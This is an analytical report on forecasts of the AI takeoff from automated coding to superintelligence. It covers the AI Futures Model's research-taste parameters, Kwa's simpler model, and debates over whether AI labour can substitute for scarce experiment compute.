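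With these values, doubling AI's taste takes a 16-fold increase in effective compute. If all of that has to come from software, the company's accumulated research must grow 2.4-fold. Each doubling of taste therefore needs 2.4 times as much research as the last. But the company is now doing research twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2.4/2 = 1.2 times as long. In general the doubling ratio is:

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

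The loop accelerates when m is larger than β. At the median, m is smaller, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. Lifland is uncertain enough about both numbers that b is below 1 in 38% of runs and below 0.7, roughly the 2025 forecast's value, in 17%.

The difference builds up over several doublings. Suppose the first takes six months:

| b | Time for five doublings | Time for ten doublings |
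|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.4 years | 1.6 years |
| 1.0 | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 3.7 years | 13 years |

The first two doublings take 10 months at b = 0.7 and 13 months at b = 1.2, so b has little effect on the first steps beyond SAR and matters much more for reaching ASI. It also doesn't describe the stretch from AC to SAR, when people still contribute some of the taste, so a run can be slow for reasons unrelated to b.

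The table also understates how much taste matters, because it assumes the first doubling takes equally long in every case. If b were 0.7 because AI's taste improved faster, the first doubling would be shorter too, and all five doublings would take about five months from the same starting position as the b = 1.2 case. Lowering b to 0.7 this way would require m to be 2.6 times its median value.

### Why the result is slower than the 2025 forecast

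The AI Futures Project attributes the lower chance of a fast takeoff mainly to its new way of estimating whether self-improvement accelerates. It attributes most of the change from that method to how quickly AI's taste improves.

The formula for b shows that the slowdown comes from the drop in m from 1 to about a quarter, not from the new estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find (β). The 2025 forecast used the equivalent of m = 1, so doubling software efficiency doubled the pace of research. If m had stayed at 1 and only β had changed to its new value, b would have been about 0.62, which is more acceleration than in the old forecast.

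A sensitivity analysis of the model supports the same conclusion. The time from AC to ASI depends very strongly on how fast taste improves with effective compute. Several other settings can stretch that time past six and a half years, including the number of steps between SAR and TED-AI. Two of these settings describe the compute bottleneck directly: how much research would slow with a tenth of the experiment compute, and how much unlimited coding labour could speed up research.

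The median is close enough to the threshold that modest changes matter. In August 2026, Lifland raised the estimated rate of improvement by about a tenth and the advantage of top researchers from 3.7-fold to fourfold, based on results from a forthcoming test of AI research taste, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). If nothing else changed, b would fall from 1.2 to about 1.07. Kokotajlo's higher estimate of the rate would bring b to about 0.9 with Lifland's β, so he and Lifland, who built the model together, would disagree about whether progress accelerates.

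### What compute still contributes

The new treatment of taste explains why the forecast changed between April and December 2025, but it doesn't show that compute is unimportant to the gap. Experiment compute affects how long every doubling takes, and the doubling ratio doesn't reflect this because it is the same whether each doubling takes six months or two months.

If a company already had 100 times today's coding labour and its research slowed at b = 1.2, ten times the experiment compute would let it run 2.9 times as many experiments. Its five doublings would take 1.3 years instead of 3.7, although each would still take 20% longer than the last. A tenfold jump in compute is large, but a forecaster who looked only at b would miss its effect because b would stay the same.

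Steady growth in compute can also cancel the slowdown. With b at 1.2, the same company needs to run 20% more experiments in each doubling than in the one before to keep the pace constant. That takes about 47% more experiment compute every six months, or slightly more than a doubling every year. Five doublings would then take 2.5 years. This calculation leaves out the growth of training compute, which raises effective compute directly and so improves taste without new ideas.

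For a given b, takeoff is faster than in the 2025 forecast. A quick investigation by the AI Futures Project suggested that growing compute was the main reason. Coding automation also contributes a little. Compute growth also keeps some runs from stalling. In most runs, though, software contributes more than half of the progress towards AGI.

Some of the slowness that the modellers attribute to taste could come from limited compute. Researchers acquire taste largely by seeing how experiments turn out, and what they learn goes out of date as models get larger and methods change. If AI acquires taste in the same way, a shortage of experiments would slow the growth of taste as well as the rest of research. In the model, taste depends on effective compute and has no direct link to the number of experiments a company has run.

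### The delay before automated coding

The new model also moved the start of takeoff. With every setting at its median, the 2025 timelines model gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder, using the version in which time horizons grow faster than exponentially. The December model gives December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks the five years down roughly as follows:

| Change to the model | Delay |
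|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Experiment compute counts as an input to research | 1 year |
| Compute and human staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| New settings, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |

The two-year item partly corrects an error. The 2025 model treated an AI that doubled the speed of research as if it would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency. But ideas get harder to find, so the same help produces less progress later. Lifland gave an extreme example on AXRP: an AI that made research a million times faster would speed up today's progress enormously but achieve little if algorithms were already almost as efficient as they could be.

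The old model also overestimated how much AI would help in the years before the superhuman coder. It assumed that an AI halfway to that milestone in effective compute would provide half the eventual uplift, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. The new model assumes less uplift from such systems. About half of the difference came from a bug, and the rest from a more cautious assumption.

The published breakdown doesn't separate slower growth in compute from slower growth in staff, so compute accounts for somewhere between one and two of the five years. All of this delay comes before takeoff begins, so it postpones both AC and TED-AI and isn't part of the gap between them.

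It can still lengthen the gap indirectly, as some runs of the online version show. In one run, the step from AC to ASI takes 2.7 years. Making the doublings of the time horizon harder to achieve delays AC to January 2040 and lengthens that step to four years and two months. The step is also four years and two months long if the current trend is slowed instead, so that AC arrives in December 2039.

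The developers say that compute and, less importantly, the human workforce grow more slowly by then. On that explanation, the late start adds about a year and a half to takeoff. But changing the date of AC also changes how abruptly AI takes over coding tasks, and the developers didn't separate the two effects, though they guessed that compute mattered more.

### Lifland's and Kokotajlo's adjustments

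Neither Lifland nor Kokotajlo fully accepts the model's takeoff forecast. Lifland raises the chance that ASI arrives within a year of AC from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. Most of the increase is in takeoffs of one to three years, whose probability rises from 17% to 30%.

Lifland's main reason is that the model leaves out AI's effect on hardware. Once AI can do research and then much of the rest of the economy's work, it could help design chips, build factories and produce more of everything a data centre needs. These changes take longer than software improvements, but Lifland thinks they might make a substantial difference within a year. They would help most in runs without a taste-only singularity, where extra chips could let a company reach ASI within three years. For the same reason, the AI Futures Project thinks the model's probability is too low even for takeoffs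 of under ten years.

Lifland also expects companies to change the kind of research they do. The model's trade-off between labour and compute reflects today's research, which people designed when skilled labour was expensive. A company with vast amounts of AI labour could choose problems that need more thought and fewer experiments.

Both adjustments loosen the compute constraint, one with more chips and the other with research that needs fewer of them, so they are some of the best evidence that compute limits matter in the model's slow runs. They are also judgements, since Lifland didn't simulate either effect. Lifland thinks unknown errors in the model would more likely make takeoff slower, but considers the reasons for speeding it up stronger.

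Brendan Halstead, another of the modellers, made the hardware correction explicit in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Halstead thinks automated hardware research would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely. Halstead's version therefore caps each run's takeoff at two, five or ten years, or leaves it uncapped, with equal probability. The caps are round numbers based on Halstead's opinion about long takeoffs, rather than on an estimate of how fast chip production could grow. Halstead also gives each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for delays that the model misses.

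The December model left out one such delay by letting a company benefit from new algorithms without waiting to train a system that used them. The August revision simulates the training run, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Limited compute can also lengthen the gap in this way, since a company with more chips could train the same model sooner.

Like Lifland, Kokotajlo moves some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones. His median time from AC to ASI is 1.5 years, compared with Lifland's two, and his model settings give faster progress even before this adjustment.

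They agree less with the model's results for late takeoffs. In its runs, an early start tends to go with a fast takeoff. Of the runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a lower b than the 2025 forecast, about twice the share among all runs. Kokotajlo suspects that a late start could instead lead to a fast takeoff. If AC took decades, companies would by then have accumulated enormous amounts of compute, and the first methods to succeed would probably waste much of it. AI researchers could then make rapid gains by fixing the waste, so the amount of compute already installed would matter more than how fast it was still growing.

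Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff than on the date of AC, and doubts that much evidence about takeoff will arrive soon. He also wants to examine the assumption that experiment compute is the main limit on automated research. Some research has to happen in sequence because each experiment depends on the result of the last, and more chips would do little to speed it up.

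## How the AI Futures Model's parameters were chosen, and what an eight-parameter model gives

The AI Futures Project took some of its model's parameters from data and describes the rest as intuitive guesses. The table lists the parameters that most affect the time from AC to TED-AI, with Lifland's central values.

| Setting | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup from unlimited coding labour | 15 (90% range 2 to about 200) | Estimates about human researchers |
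| Substitution between coding labour and experiment compute (ρ) | −0.155 | Estimates about human researchers |
| Yearly growth in the company's compute | About twofold in 2030, falling to 1.25-fold by 2058 | Projection |
| Value a top researcher gets from an experiment, relative to the median researcher | 3.7 | Survey |
| Growth in effective compute that takes AI from median to top taste | About 200-fold | Analogy with other skills |
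| Rate at which ideas get harder to find (β) | 0.315 | Fit to past progress |

### Experiment compute

The first two settings come from thought experiments. Lifland told AXRP that one question in the surveys behind the 2025 forecast was how much slower research would go with a tenth of the experiment compute. The December model has a setting for the same quantity, and with Lifland's values its formula implies that research would slow to about 36% of today's pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed 40% in 2025, so experiment compute limits research about as much as before.

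Unlimited coding labour would multiply the number of experiments a company can run by some maximum, or ceiling. Estimates of this ceiling vary widely, but the choice has a much smaller effect on the pace of experiments. With ρ at its median, a hundredfold increase in coding labour multiplies the number of experiments by 1.2 when the ceiling is 2, by 2 when it is 15, and by 3.3 when it is 200. A hundredfold difference in the ceiling changes the pace less than threefold because a company with 100 times today's coding labour is still far below the higher ceilings.

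A deeper problem is that all these estimates concern human researchers. Kwa pointed out that a superhuman researcher might learn to get the same information from experiments that use less compute, and that AI coders might coordinate better than people do. Either change would ease the compute bottleneck. The model's developers agreed that the model should ideally give AI labour its own penalty for working in parallel.

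### Growth in compute

The developers feed the model a projection of compute growth, which they expect to slow as companies run into limits on chip production, investment and energy. In Kwa's approximation of the projection, a company's compute doubles in 2030, and yearly growth then falls steadily to 1.25-fold by 2058. Lifland told AXRP that the forecast dates would be significantly earlier without this slowdown.

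Growth has been faster than that so far. Epoch AI (2026) reported in November that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that money pays for serving customers, which doesn't speed up research. The figures also don't rule out a slowdown in the 2030s, since three more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic's annual spending from $40 billion to more than $2.5 trillion.

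*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how much slower compute growth could delay AI progress, assuming that algorithms improve in proportion to growth in compute. Under this assumption, if compute growth halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's projections of its own compute spending, the paper estimates that AI would reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability about seven years later than if the simple trend continued.

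This dependence on compute is stronger than the AI Futures Model assumes, and the evidence for it is limited. Within two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both. These results show the effect of extra training compute when the algorithms stay the same. But much of the seven-year delay comes from assuming that algorithms would improve more slowly if compute grew more slowly, which these results don't test.

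### How much better the best researchers are

The 3.7 figure comes mostly from surveys. The model puts a top researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies the value of an experiment by about 1.5.

The developers used a survey with 12 responses to check the assumption that this factor stays constant. The factor per standard deviation was almost the same from the 90th percentile to the top as from the median to the top. With so few responses, this gives limited support for the assumption within the human range. But the model also applies the assumption to a superintelligent AI researcher, about nine standard deviations above the median, and a survey of people can't test it at that level.

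If top researchers were 5.3 times as good as median ones instead of 3.7, with the other settings unchanged, the doubling ratio b would fall from 1.2 to 1, and self-improvement driven by taste alone would stop slowing down. A survey probably can't reliably tell 3.7 from 5.3, since nobody has a good way to measure the value of an experiment.

Kwa also questions the model's use of an average to combine the research taste of a company's whole staff. The best few researchers set the direction for everyone else, so their taste should count for more. The developers had meant to change this but ran out of time. If Kwa is right, companies already get much of the benefit of top-level taste, so an AI that matched it would add less than the model predicts.

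### How fast AI's taste improves

Lifland told AXRP that the speed at which AI's research taste improves "essentially hasn't been studied at all, publicly at least". Researchers have compared AI-generated research ideas with human ones and tested whether AI can predict the results of experiments, but a score for one model doesn't give a rate of improvement.

The modellers therefore drew on other skills in which AI has already moved through the human range. They estimated how quickly it did so, combined the results, and assumed that AI would move through the human range of research taste at about the same speed. Multiplying this speed by the spread between median and top researchers gives the m in the formula for b.

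The next table varies only the result of that analogy. The middle column assumes that effective compute grows tenfold a year.

| Effective compute needed to go from median to top taste | Years of progress at tenfold a year | Doubling ratio b |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 64-fold | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 200-fold (Lifland's median) | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 1,000-fold | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 10,000-fold | 4.0 | 2.3 |

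At the median, a difference of about six months in the time taken to cross the human range determines whether progress accelerates or slows. The analogy can't be precise to within six months.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The skills in which AI has already crossed the human range tend to have plenty of data or automatic scoring. Research taste has little of either, so it may improve more slowly. But many comparisons of AI with people run from ordinary performers to champions, whereas researchers at a leading AI company are already a select group. If their range is narrower, AI might cross it sooner. The first direct evidence comes from the test of research taste behind the August 2026 revision. It raised Lifland's estimate by only about a tenth, which is mildly reassuring, though it is only one test.

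How quickly research taste improves also determines how much effective compute the later milestones require. The model measures the distance from SAR to TED-AI in jumps, each as large as the one from a median to a top researcher. At Lifland's settings, each jump requires another 200-fold increase in effective compute. The number of jumps is a guess, and one more or one fewer could change the interval substantially even if the supply of compute stayed the same.

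### How fast ideas get harder to find

The modellers have better data for β. They start their simulation around 2012 or 2015 and choose the value that makes its output match the software progress that followed. Lifland says earlier forecasts instead borrowed the number from similar fields or estimated it crudely.

If research effort grows at a steady rate for long enough, β is approximately the growth rate of effort divided by the growth rate of software efficiency, with both measured in logarithms. If software efficiency grew fivefold a year, a β of 0.315 would mean that research effort grew by about 66% a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that software efficiency grew only 3.5-fold a year. With the same growth in effort, that estimate would make β about 0.4 and raise b from 1.2 to about 1.5.

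This helps explain why the time from AC to ASI is so sensitive to the estimate of software progress in 2024. The fit also depends on the rest of the model, because nobody observed past research effort directly. The simulation calculates it from staff and compute, using the same uncertain formula it applies to the future. So a mistake about how much experiments mattered in the past would also make β wrong.

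### Kwa's criticism and the update of early 2026

In a note for METR, Kwa objects that the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters make it hard to understand and prone to overfitting. One parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, and changing it alone can move the arrival of AC from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to estimate this parameter precisely and would rather use estimates of uplift, which here means how much AI multiplies the output of labour in AI research.

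Lifland largely accepts that intuition drives the result. Lifland told AXRP that the 2025 forecast set the corresponding number at 0.9 because that seemed roughly reasonable, and that the model included no uncertainty about it. The December model fits the parameter to data and gives it a range, but people with different intuitions can still fit the same data and get very different dates. Lifland called this unavoidable until forecasters agree more closely on which trend to extrapolate and what level would amount to AC.

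Kokotajlo prefers faster-than-exponential growth because an exponential trend would never reach an infinite time horizon. With his other settings unchanged, an exponential trend would delay AC by five years, to 2034. If the horizon also doubled every four months, as it has recently, AC would arrive in 2030.

Kwa argued that existing evidence counts against the late dates. An uplift of 1.6 at the start of 2026 would mean that AI had automated 37.5% of the work, by the rule that uplift equals 1/(1−f), where f is the automated share. If that share was at most 20% a year earlier, it was rising steeply, and on the same curve it would reach 95% at a time horizon of about 14 years, far below Lifland's median requirement of 125 years for AC.

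The developers replied that they now estimated uplift at 1.8 (the 1.6 on their website was out of date) and that there was too little evidence about uplift to support the argument. After discussion, they and Kwa agreed that uplift could plausibly be the better basis by the end of 2026. Kokotajlo had already written that he would prefer to extrapolate uplift if the data existed. But the data may be hard to get. Daniel Filan, AXRP's host, said METR had found that it could no longer measure uplift properly because people didn't want to work without AI, though it was still trying.

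Three months after releasing the model, its developers changed several of these settings. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. METR had released updated measurements that showed a faster trend, and new models had kept up with it. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

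| | AC median before | AC median after |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |

(The dates Lifland gave AXRP predate this update.) The medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the gap between the two milestones hardly changed. The only revisions to takeoff itself were minor changes to Kokotajlo's settings, which made it slightly faster. Unexpectedly quick progress in coding therefore changed the forecasters' estimates of when takeoff would start much more than their estimates of how long it would last. An early AC does tend to come with a fast takeoff in the model, but partly because its developers assumed that AI that improves quickly at coding also improves quickly at research taste.

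### Kwa's simpler model

Kwa published an alternative in February 2026, after about 15 hours of work. It has eight parameters and makes no use of time horizons. Software efficiency, S, grows according to:

S′ = (L / (1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

S′ is how much S grows per unit of time. L is human labour, C is the company's physical compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so their effective labour is L/(1−f). The exponents α and ζ (zeta) set how much research gains from extra labour and compute, respectively. Dividing both sides by S gives Jones's equation, with a Cobb-Douglas function for research input.

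The automated share depends on effective compute, C × S, through an S-shaped curve:

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how steeply that share rises from there. The share approaches 100% but never reaches it.

| Parameter | Range or path |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | Fivefold a year |
| Automated share in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
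| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of the two exponents, α/(α+ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Sum of the exponents, α+ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then follows the slowing path described above |

Kwa calls these educated guesses, drawn from other forecasting models and from asking around. Under the range for 1/v, going from 50% to 73% automation takes 4.5 to 67 times the effective compute. Kwa's colleague David Rein would start the range for 1/v at 2.1 instead of 1.5, which would make automation slower. The range for labour is broadly in line with other models. With 100 times the coders, the AI Futures Model's median settings give the same gain as an exponent of 0.15, and Davidson and Houlden's formula implies an exponent of about 0.3 for extra workers.

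In the median simulation, AI automates 99% of AI research in 2032 (the note gives mid-2032 in one place and late 2032 in another). In most simulations, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times today's level by 2035. Kwa concludes that AI will probably transform research by the mid-2030s even if it never fully automates coding or acquires superhuman taste.

### Why automation speeds it up so little

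Setting every uncertain parameter to the middle of its range gives 99% automation in autumn 2032, close to the median. In this central case α is about 0.21, ζ is 0.69, β is 0.65, and AI starts with 37.5% of the tasks. The next table shows what changes between January 2026 and the date of 99% automation.

| Quantity | Increase | Effect on the growth rate of software efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 290-fold | Multiplies it by 49 |
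| Human staff | 11-fold | Multiplies it by 1.7 |
| Labour productivity, through automation | 62-fold | Multiplies it by 2.4 |
| Software efficiency already achieved | 7,300-fold | Divides it by 325 |

Research input grows about 200-fold, but ideas get 325 times harder to find, so growth in software efficiency slows from fivefold a year at the start to about 2.7-fold a year in 2032. Nearly complete automation of research contributes a factor of only 2.4.

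That factor is small for two reasons. People still do the last 1% of the work, so automation can't make labour more than 100 times as productive as it would be without AI. The low labour exponent then shrinks the gain. Raising automation to 99.9% would make labour another ten times as productive but speed up research only 1.6-fold, about as much as doubling compute would.

These assumptions also rule out a software intelligence explosion. Once AI does nearly all the tasks, L/(1−f) grows in proportion to S^v, so the research input from better software grows as S^(α×v). Software progress could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips only if α × v were larger than β. Kwa's ranges allow α × v to be at most about 0.23, and β is at least 0.3. Because the result follows from the ranges and the shape of the curve, the simulations provide no independent evidence that such an explosion is unlikely.

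Diminishing returns (β) and the steepness of the automation curve have the largest effect on the date. Even a β of 0.9 delays 99% automation only to 2034, and only a high β combined with slow automation pushes the date past 2036. Labour's share has a modest effect because effective labour and compute both grow quickly, by about 700-fold and 290-fold in the central case. Because the ratio between them changes little, the AI Futures Project's developers agreed that a Cobb-Douglas function is a reasonable approximation for Kwa's model. They said it would not be reasonable for their own model, where AI can take over all of the coding and the ratio can shift much further.

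### Changing the growth of compute

The same central case shows how much a change in compute growth would matter, particularly for going from 90% to 99% automation.

| Growth of compute | 90% automation | 99% automation | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa's path | Early 2029 | Autumn 2032 | 3.6 years |
| 2.6-fold a year, with no slowdown | Early 2029 | Early 2032 | 3.0 years |
| Fourfold a year until 2030, then Kwa's slowing rates | Mid-2028 | Late summer 2030 | 2.2 years |
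| None after the end of 2029 | Early 2029 | Late 2040s | About 18 years |

Compute growth affects the result mainly in two ways. It lets the company run more experiments, and it directly raises effective compute, which lets AI do more tasks. Stopping growth in 2030 removes both effects. AI would still be doing about 97% of the tasks by late 2032, but the last two percentage points would take another decade and a half. The planned slowdown adds only about seven months, because most of the increase happens before the slowdown has much effect.

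This multi-year gap depends heavily on compute, but it isn't the gap between AC and TED-AI. Kwa's model treats coding and research taste as one kind of work and doesn't cover abilities outside AI research. Kwa therefore offers it as a forecast of when AC or SAR will arrive. Kwa also notes that if superhuman taste made research orders of magnitude more efficient, later progress could be faster than the equations allow.

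The dates are also less certain than the simulations suggest. The AI Futures Model's developers thought it implausible to be so confident of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa replied that their own overall view was more uncertain than the model. Kwa would like to check the model against the years before 2026, but AI automated so little research before 2025 that there is almost no data to use.

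## Can AI researchers make up for a shortage of experiment compute?

Forecasts of a fast takeoff rely on AI labour replacing experiments that a company lacks the chips to run. The forecasters based their estimates of how well labour can replace compute mostly on surveys and their own judgement. In an April 2025 note for Forethought, Davidson argued that compute is probably a weak bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, from the hiring and compute use of four AI companies.

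### How tight the bottleneck could be

Sceptics estimate the size of the compute bottleneck using values of σ from other parts of the economy. Researchers at Epoch AI, for example, used an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. In Davidson's version of the formula, which gives labour and compute equal weight, that value caps software progress at about six times today's pace.

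Davidson had heard that economists' estimates run from about 0.45 to 0.87. The next table gives his ceilings for several values of σ, and the same formula's speedups for finite amounts of labour.

| σ | 1,000 times the labour | 100,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.87 | 13 | 34 | 102 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
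| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 32 | 316 | No limit |

Davidson thinks σ for AI research most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, and that the exact value within this range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That is true of whether progress explodes, but with only 1,000 times the labour, progress is already three times as fast at the top of his range as at the bottom. A gap that lasts four months at the top would last a year at the bottom.

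### Why AI research may differ from manufacturing

Davidson mostly argues that estimates from factories are a poor guide to AI research. Economists usually measure σ where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. Their estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, which Charles Jones attributes to firms eventually inventing ways of working that suit their new mix of inputs. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks. This seems optimistic, because finding out which low-compute methods work would require experiments.

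Davidson also lists things that abundant AI labour could do with the same chips:

- run experiments at a smaller scale and extrapolate the results
- choose and design experiments better, and stop unpromising ones early
- optimise every layer of the software so that the chips do more useful work
- pursue improvements that need few large experiments, such as better training data or better scaffolding (the software that gives a finished model tools and organises its work)

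A washing machine factory has no real equivalent of the first item. The last item matters because a company needs only one workable route to better AI, while the CES formula treats research as limited mainly by its scarcest input. Still, these routes use some compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) counts generating synthetic data among the uses of a company's compute before the final training run.

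Economists' estimates also describe what happens when firms add workers, but AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey in which eight human researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher. Their median guess was six times. Kokotajlo and Lifland used a more cautious factor of 2.5 in their forecast.

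Davidson finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman labour would speed up progress less than 10-fold, and somewhat implausible that the speed-up would be less than 30-fold. This intuition, which he formed partly by talking to AI researchers, is his main reason for putting σ above 0.83. He accepts that a sceptic could simply believe the maximum speed-up is low. The researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed how uncertain they were. Even the top of their range is below 30, although they were not asked to imagine unlimited labour.

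Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defines this as a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute in under a year without new hardware. Getting from AC to TED-AI could take a much smaller increase, so a bottleneck could prevent an explosion of that size and still allow a short gap between the two.

### Whether better software provides more experiments

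Another of Davidson's arguments would remove the ceiling altogether. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both inputs to research then double, so total research input doubles whatever the value of σ. Progress accelerates if r, the returns to software research, is above 1, the same condition as when research needs only labour.

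This works only if experiments on models of a fixed capability remain useful. Suppose researchers instead need experiments close in size to the company's largest training run. The number they can run is then the company's research compute divided by the compute in that training run. Better algorithms make the experiments and the training run more efficient by the same factor, so they don't change this ratio, and compute again caps the number of experiments.

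A company could avoid the shortage for a while by not training anything more capable. It would use each efficiency gain to reduce the compute its existing models need and run more experiments on them, then train a much better model later. Methods developed on the smaller models might fail on the larger one.

Davidson doubts that near-frontier experiments are essential. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is evidence against a strict need for large experiments. But the number of researchers and total compute both rose enormously during those years, so the record doesn't show what happens when compute stops growing.

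### Whitfill and Wu's data

Whitfill and Wu's estimate also depends on whether they count compute or frontier experiments. Their 27 observations, each for one company in one year, cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023.

| Quantity | How they measured it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Headcount from PitchBook, a business data provider | Includes staff who don't do research |
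| Wages | DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts, with gaps filled from job adverts and salary websites | Many values are estimates |
| Price of compute | Cost of renting the chips each company probably used, per operation | The mix of chips is partly guesswork |
| Training compute | Sum over each company's models in Epoch AI's database | Assumes no change in years without a major model |
| Research compute | One third of training compute | Applies one press report about OpenAI in 2024 to every company and year |

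They assume that each company picks the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the amount of research it wants. The mix then follows a simple rule:

log(research compute per worker) = constant + σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute)

If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company uses σ% more compute per worker. A large σ means compute easily replaces labour. Each company has its own constant, so the estimate of σ comes from changes within companies over time.

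In this baseline version, σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then replace research compute with the number of frontier experiments by adding the logarithm of training compute to the regression. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more frontier experiments. Allowing for errors in the data raises the standard errors to 0.66 and 0.42, but the two versions still give conflicting estimates.

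### Why one change reverses the answer

A made-up example shows how the same history can support both results. Suppose a company's largest training run and its research compute both grow 1,000-fold, its staff grows 2.6-fold, and compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages.

Research compute per worker has then grown about 380-fold in response to a tenfold fall in its price relative to wages. This implies a σ of 2.6, which suggests that the company replaced labour with cheap compute. But a frontier experiment now uses 1,000 times as much compute, so it costs 100 times as much relative to wages. The company can still run the same number of frontier experiments, so it has cut experiments per worker only 2.6-fold in response to a 100-fold rise in price. This implies a σ of 0.2, which suggests that it kept running them despite their higher price. The estimate of σ therefore depends on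 whether an experiment is defined as a fixed amount of compute or as a frontier run.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different samples and methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Sample or method | σ, counting compute | σ, counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
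| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in labour costs | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The baseline estimate of σ isn't very stable, although the paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout. Recalculating the price of compute lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1, and the estimate for 2020 onwards is too imprecise to rule out values below 1.

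The frontier version gives steadier estimates but has a worse problem. Because research compute is always a third of training compute in these data, the number of frontier experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Once the regression controls for training compute, only headcount can vary in the compute-to-labour ratio. A σ near zero therefore means that, for a given amount of training compute, headcount didn't respond to the price of labour relative to compute. That could be because experiments and researchers are hard to substitute for each other, or because these companies were growing so fast that they hired everyone they wanted whatever the wage.

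The assumed ratio of one third is also doubtful. Denain and Wu find that final training runs use a minority of research and development compute, based on evidence from the stock market listings of the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. If research compute were ten times the assumed amount for every company and year, the estimates of σ wouldn't change, because the constant would absorb the error. But if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong.

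One reason to prefer the frontier version is that adding training compute to the regression completely changed σ, which shouldn't have happened if the baseline were correct. The baseline is therefore probably wrong, but the frontier version could be wrong too. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Better data of the same kind would still describe human researchers of roughly constant skill and speed, so they couldn't show how well much smarter AI researchers would cope with a shortage of compute.

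### A company with one slow researcher

In Davidson's formula, the ceiling also depends on how balanced companies' labour and compute are today. A commenter on Forethought's note illustrated this with a hypothetical company that has as much compute as a leading AI company has today but only one researcher, Bob, who is as good as a typical employee but thinks ten times slower. With σ at 0.7 and equal weights, the formula would imply that unlimited superhuman labour could make Bob's company only about six times faster, but real companies are already far more than six times faster than Bob's.

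The mistake is to give labour and compute equal weight at Bob's company, where labour is desperately scarce. Let s be the percentage by which research input rises when labour rises by 1%. The ceiling relative to the present is then:

ceiling = (1 − s)^(1/ρ)

With σ at 0.71 (ρ = −0.4), the ceiling varies widely with s:

| s, labour's current influence | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| One third | 2.8 |
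| One half | 5.7 |
| 0.7 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 316 |

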